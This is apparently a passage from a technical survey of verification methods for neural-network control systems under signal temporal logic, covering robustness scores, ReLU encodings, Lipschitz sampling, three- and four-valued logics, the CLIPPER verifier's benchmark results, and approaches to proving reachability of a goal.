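A signal with a positive score satisfies the formula, and one with a negative score violates it. Suppose a robot's distance d from an obstacle is 5.0, 3.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0 metres at steps 0 to 4.

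- For G[0,4](d ≥ 1), the values of d − 1 are 4.0, 2.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. The smallest is 0.5, so the score is 0.5.
- For F[2,4](d ≥ 3), the values of d − 3 at steps 2 to 4 are −1.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The largest is 1.0, so the score is 1.0.

The conjunction of the two formulas has a score of 0.5. The first score means that the robot could be almost half a metre closer to the obstacle at every step without violating the formula. With the interval [2,3], the second score would be −0.5.

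The size of a score depends on the units. Measuring d in centimetres would turn 0.5 into 50. If a formula mixes metres and radians, computing the score means comparing numbers with no common scale, so only its sign is easy to interpret.

### Turning the formula into a network

The score uses only minima and maxima, and ReLU units can compute both:

min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y)  and  max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x).

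Hashemi and colleagues turn any STL formula with a time limit into a ReLU network that takes the list of states on a path and outputs the formula's score. The network uses four ReLU units to compute the minimum or maximum of two values. Comparing values in pairs keeps the network shallow, so the minimum of 100 values takes seven rounds.

They place this network after a second one that computes the path from the initial state. Each block of the second network calculates one more state and copies the earlier ones. If the controller is also a ReLU network, and the environment is either a ReLU network or linear, the whole chain is a single ReLU network from the initial state to the score. The system satisfies the formula if the score is positive for every initial state, and any tool that bounds a network's output can check this.

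The researchers used a tool with two modes. The exact mode splits the set of possible values whenever a ReLU unit could be either active or inactive, which can produce exponentially many sets. The approximate mode keeps one larger set. The table lists the range of scores each mode found.

| Specification | Steps | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region between steps 75 and 100, avoid two others | 100 | 0.0150 to 0.0161 (1,167 s) | −0.0319 to 0.0256 (35 s) |
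| Reach a region between steps 35 and 50, avoid two others | 50 | 0.00576 to 0.00581 (1,903 s) | −0.0308 to 0.0136 (43 s) |
| Cruise control: if the gap gets too small, restore it within 3 steps | 53 | 15.9 to 38.5 (260 s) | 11.7 to 41.7 (24 s) |

All three specifications hold, but the approximate mode could prove only the last. It was inconclusive on the other two because its ranges for them include negative scores.

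More complex formulas took longer to verify. In a small artificial system, verifying that the system visits two regions in order within set time intervals took 78 seconds. Three regions took 1,955 seconds and four took 2,369. Moving the last interval of the four-region formula back by one step made the formula false for some initial states, with scores as low as −0.33.

In the three cases in the table, the environment was a ReLU network trained on 1 to 1.5 million simulated steps. The lowest score in the first case is only 0.015, so a small error in the environment model could reverse the verdict for that case.

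### Sampling with a Lipschitz bound

For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, Hashemi and colleagues propose a sampling method. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the initial state by a distance r changes the score by at most L·r. The verifier divides the initial states into boxes and runs the system from every corner. If the lowest corner score in a box is greater than L times the box's diagonal, the score is positive throughout the box. With L = 2 and a lowest score of 0.3, for example, the diagonal has to be shorter than 0.15. A corner with a negative score is a counterexample. If the test is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and tests the smaller boxes.

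The test is stricter than necessary. Boxes twice as wide would be enough, because every point in a box is within half a diagonal of some corner. The researchers call the method sound and complete, but it can run forever if the lowest score over all initial states is exactly zero.

In an example with two state variables, all four initial boxes failed the test. Half of the 16 smaller boxes passed, and splitting the other eight once more completed the proof after 90 seconds. A quadrotor with six state variables needed at least 64 boxes, most of which took about 40 minutes each.

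A good value for L is hard to find. A simple bound multiplies together the largest possible stretch at each step, so a stretch of 1.2 per step gives a bound of about 9,100 after 50 steps. Hashemi and colleagues get tighter bounds by optimising over the whole chain of networks. But when they used nonlinear equations of motion directly, instead of a trained or linear model, the bounds were too loose to give a conclusive result.

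### True, false or unknown

A verifier can also evaluate STL formulas directly on enclosures, which works for nonlinear systems in continuous time without a trained model. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, which treats the system as a sequence of reachable sets. In the three-valued version that Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026), in *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, use, an atom is:

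- true if the enclosure lies entirely inside the region that the atom describes
- false if it lies entirely outside
- unknown if it overlaps the boundary.

The verifier can often reach a true or false verdict even when some atoms are unknown, because "false and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true. If the final verdict is unknown, the verifier has to refine the enclosures.

Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2024), add a fourth truth value to distinguish formulas that are unknown because an enclosure overlaps a boundary from those that are unknown because the reachable sets have not been computed far enough ahead. Their verifier checks the formula while it is still computing the reachable sets, so it can stop early. For instance, if all reachable states are in the goal after two seconds, "eventually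 goal within 100 seconds" is true and the verifier doesn't need to compute the remaining 98 seconds.

Besset and colleagues attach a marker to every unknown interval that records which enclosure caused it and why. If an enclosure overlaps a boundary, the verifier divides its time interval and recomputes that part more precisely. If the tube is too short, the verifier extends it. On one nested formula, refining with markers was seven times as fast as refining without them.

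Only some unknown parts of a formula are worth refining. Suppose the formula is "A or B", both are unknown, and on the planned path A is false and B is true. Settling A as false leaves the formula unknown, so only B is worth refining. In *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications*, Besset, Tillet and colleagues (2026) extract such dependencies within milliseconds, even with hundreds of markers. They then compute the smallest change to the control inputs that makes the formula certainly true.

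More precise enclosures do not always help. In the earlier one-dimensional system, where the controller cancels positive states and the environment adds ±0.5, every path is "outside" (below −0.75 or above −0.25) at step 1 or step 2. The exact reachable sets at those steps are {−0.5, 0.5} and {−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5}. Both contain −0.5, which is not outside, so the sets alone leave "eventually outside" unknown. To prove it, the verifier has to treat the two values of the first disturbance separately. After +0.5, the state is outside at step 1, and after −0.5 it is outside at step 2.

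A verdict of "false" is also hard to obtain because it requires every path to violate the formula. A faulty system usually has both good and bad paths, so the verdict remains "unknown" and an engineer needs a concrete path that violates the formula to demonstrate the fault.

A proof that covers only some values of the uncertain quantities can still be useful if their probabilities are known. Besset and colleagues consider a car driven by a neural network, with random errors in its steering and throttle. They find a set of error values for which the formula is certainly true. The probability of that set, 85.3%, is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula. Random simulations gave an estimate of about 98% for the actual probability.

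### Branch-and-bound for the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a verifier that combines enclosures with case splitting. CLIPPER puts linear lower and upper bounds on each nonlinear part of the network and the dynamics, then chains these bounds over all time steps. The resulting bounds on a later state are linear in the initial state and the disturbances, so they preserve relationships that a box would lose.

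If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem in two, using the split it estimates would improve the bounds most. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step, not only at the start, or split on whether a ReLU unit is active. In the main experiments, it never split on a ReLU unit, because most of the error came from the dynamics. In a car model whose controller has 500 units, the initial pass left only seven undecided.

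Splitting at later steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial states into the same number of cases, but took 15 to 25% longer.

The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of the ARCH friendly competition, which also includes VerticalCAS. These are the times in seconds for the eight problems whose specifications hold. A dash means a tool gave no conclusive answer or could not handle the problem. OvertPoly is an earlier MILP-based tool that accepts only ReLU controllers.

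| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562.0 |
| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | – |
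| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | – |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications and CORA proved five. The paper reports ten solved problems for CLIPPER, but four of these have false specifications, and for those CLIPPER only computed reachable sets. CORA was faster on the car and navigation problems, probably because their dynamics rotate the set of states. CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, so it suffers from the wrapping effect.

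The researchers ran all the tools themselves, so these times are not official competition results. They checked the settings against each tool's competition scripts, but they replaced the competition's continuous-time systems with Euler steps, which add the current rate of change times a step length δ to the state.

Euler steps can change a system's behaviour considerably. In the TORA problems, a cart on a spring oscillates, and the rotating weight can push it only weakly. Each Euler step of size δ multiplies the size of the oscillation by √(1 + δ²), but the real cart's oscillation does not grow this way. Two of the four false specifications use δ = 0.5 and require the cart to reach a goal region. By my calculation, the artificial growth keeps the cart out of that region whatever the controller does, so nothing about the continuous system can be inferred from these failures.

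For TORA 1, the paper gives a step size of δ = 1. With that step size, the oscillation would grow by about 41% per step and leave the permitted region within five steps under any controller. But five tools proved that the cart stays inside for 20 steps, so the experiments probably used a smaller step size.

### Proving that some path reaches the goal

An enclosure that touches a goal does not prove that any path reaches it. In the rotation example, the box after eight steps contains the point (10, 10), while the real system never gets further than 1.42 from the origin. STL also has no path quantifiers, so none of the methods above can verify that recovery always remains possible (AG EF recovered).

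A simulated path that reaches the goal is a witness only for its own starting state. To cover infinitely many starting states, a verifier could fix the environment's responses and compute an ordinary enclosure under them. If the final enclosure lies entirely inside the goal, every starting state has a path to it. If no single sequence of responses works, the verifier can split the starting states and choose a sequence for each part. Applying the same check to enclosures of all the states the system can reach would prove a bounded form of AG EF recovered.

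This requires a search for suitable responses. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses a similar search to repair controllers that fail verification. Given a box of states, the search looks for one action that is safe for the whole box, then for a safe action for each box that can follow, and so on. That search is over the controller's actions, but a search over the environment's responses could have the same structure.

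Another option is an inner approximation, a set that contains only states the system can reach. *RINO* (Goubault and Putot) computes inner and outer approximations for neural controllers with differentiable activation functions, which include tanh but not ReLU. If the inner set overlaps the goal, at least one initial state has a path to the goal, but a specification such as EF goal requires a path from every initial state. Their lecture notes, *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, extend the approach to reachability problems with arbitrary combinations of "for all" and "there exists", which could express this requirement.

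A verifier can also work backwards from the goal. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) presents algorithms for nonlinear systems that approximate the set of states from which the system may reach a target and the set from which it must. An inner approximation of the "may" set would prove EF goal for every state it contains. The paper applies its algorithms to the requirement that all paths reach a goal and avoid unsafe states, and it notes that the inner approximations still scale poorly with the number of state variables.

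Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which solves a differential equation over the whole state space, could provide the same information. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute the states from which some sequence of disturbances and perception errors leads to a failure. Replacing the failure region with a goal would give the states that satisfy EF goal. However, the computation is exact only when the controller is simple enough that the worst disturbance can be found at every state. For neural networks, they use bounds on the possible actions, which makes the set too large. This is safe when the set represents danger, but a set computed for EF goal could wrongly include states that have no path to the goal.

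These tools supply parts of what a branching-time verifier for nonlinear systems would need, but none accepts a formula with nested path quantifiers.
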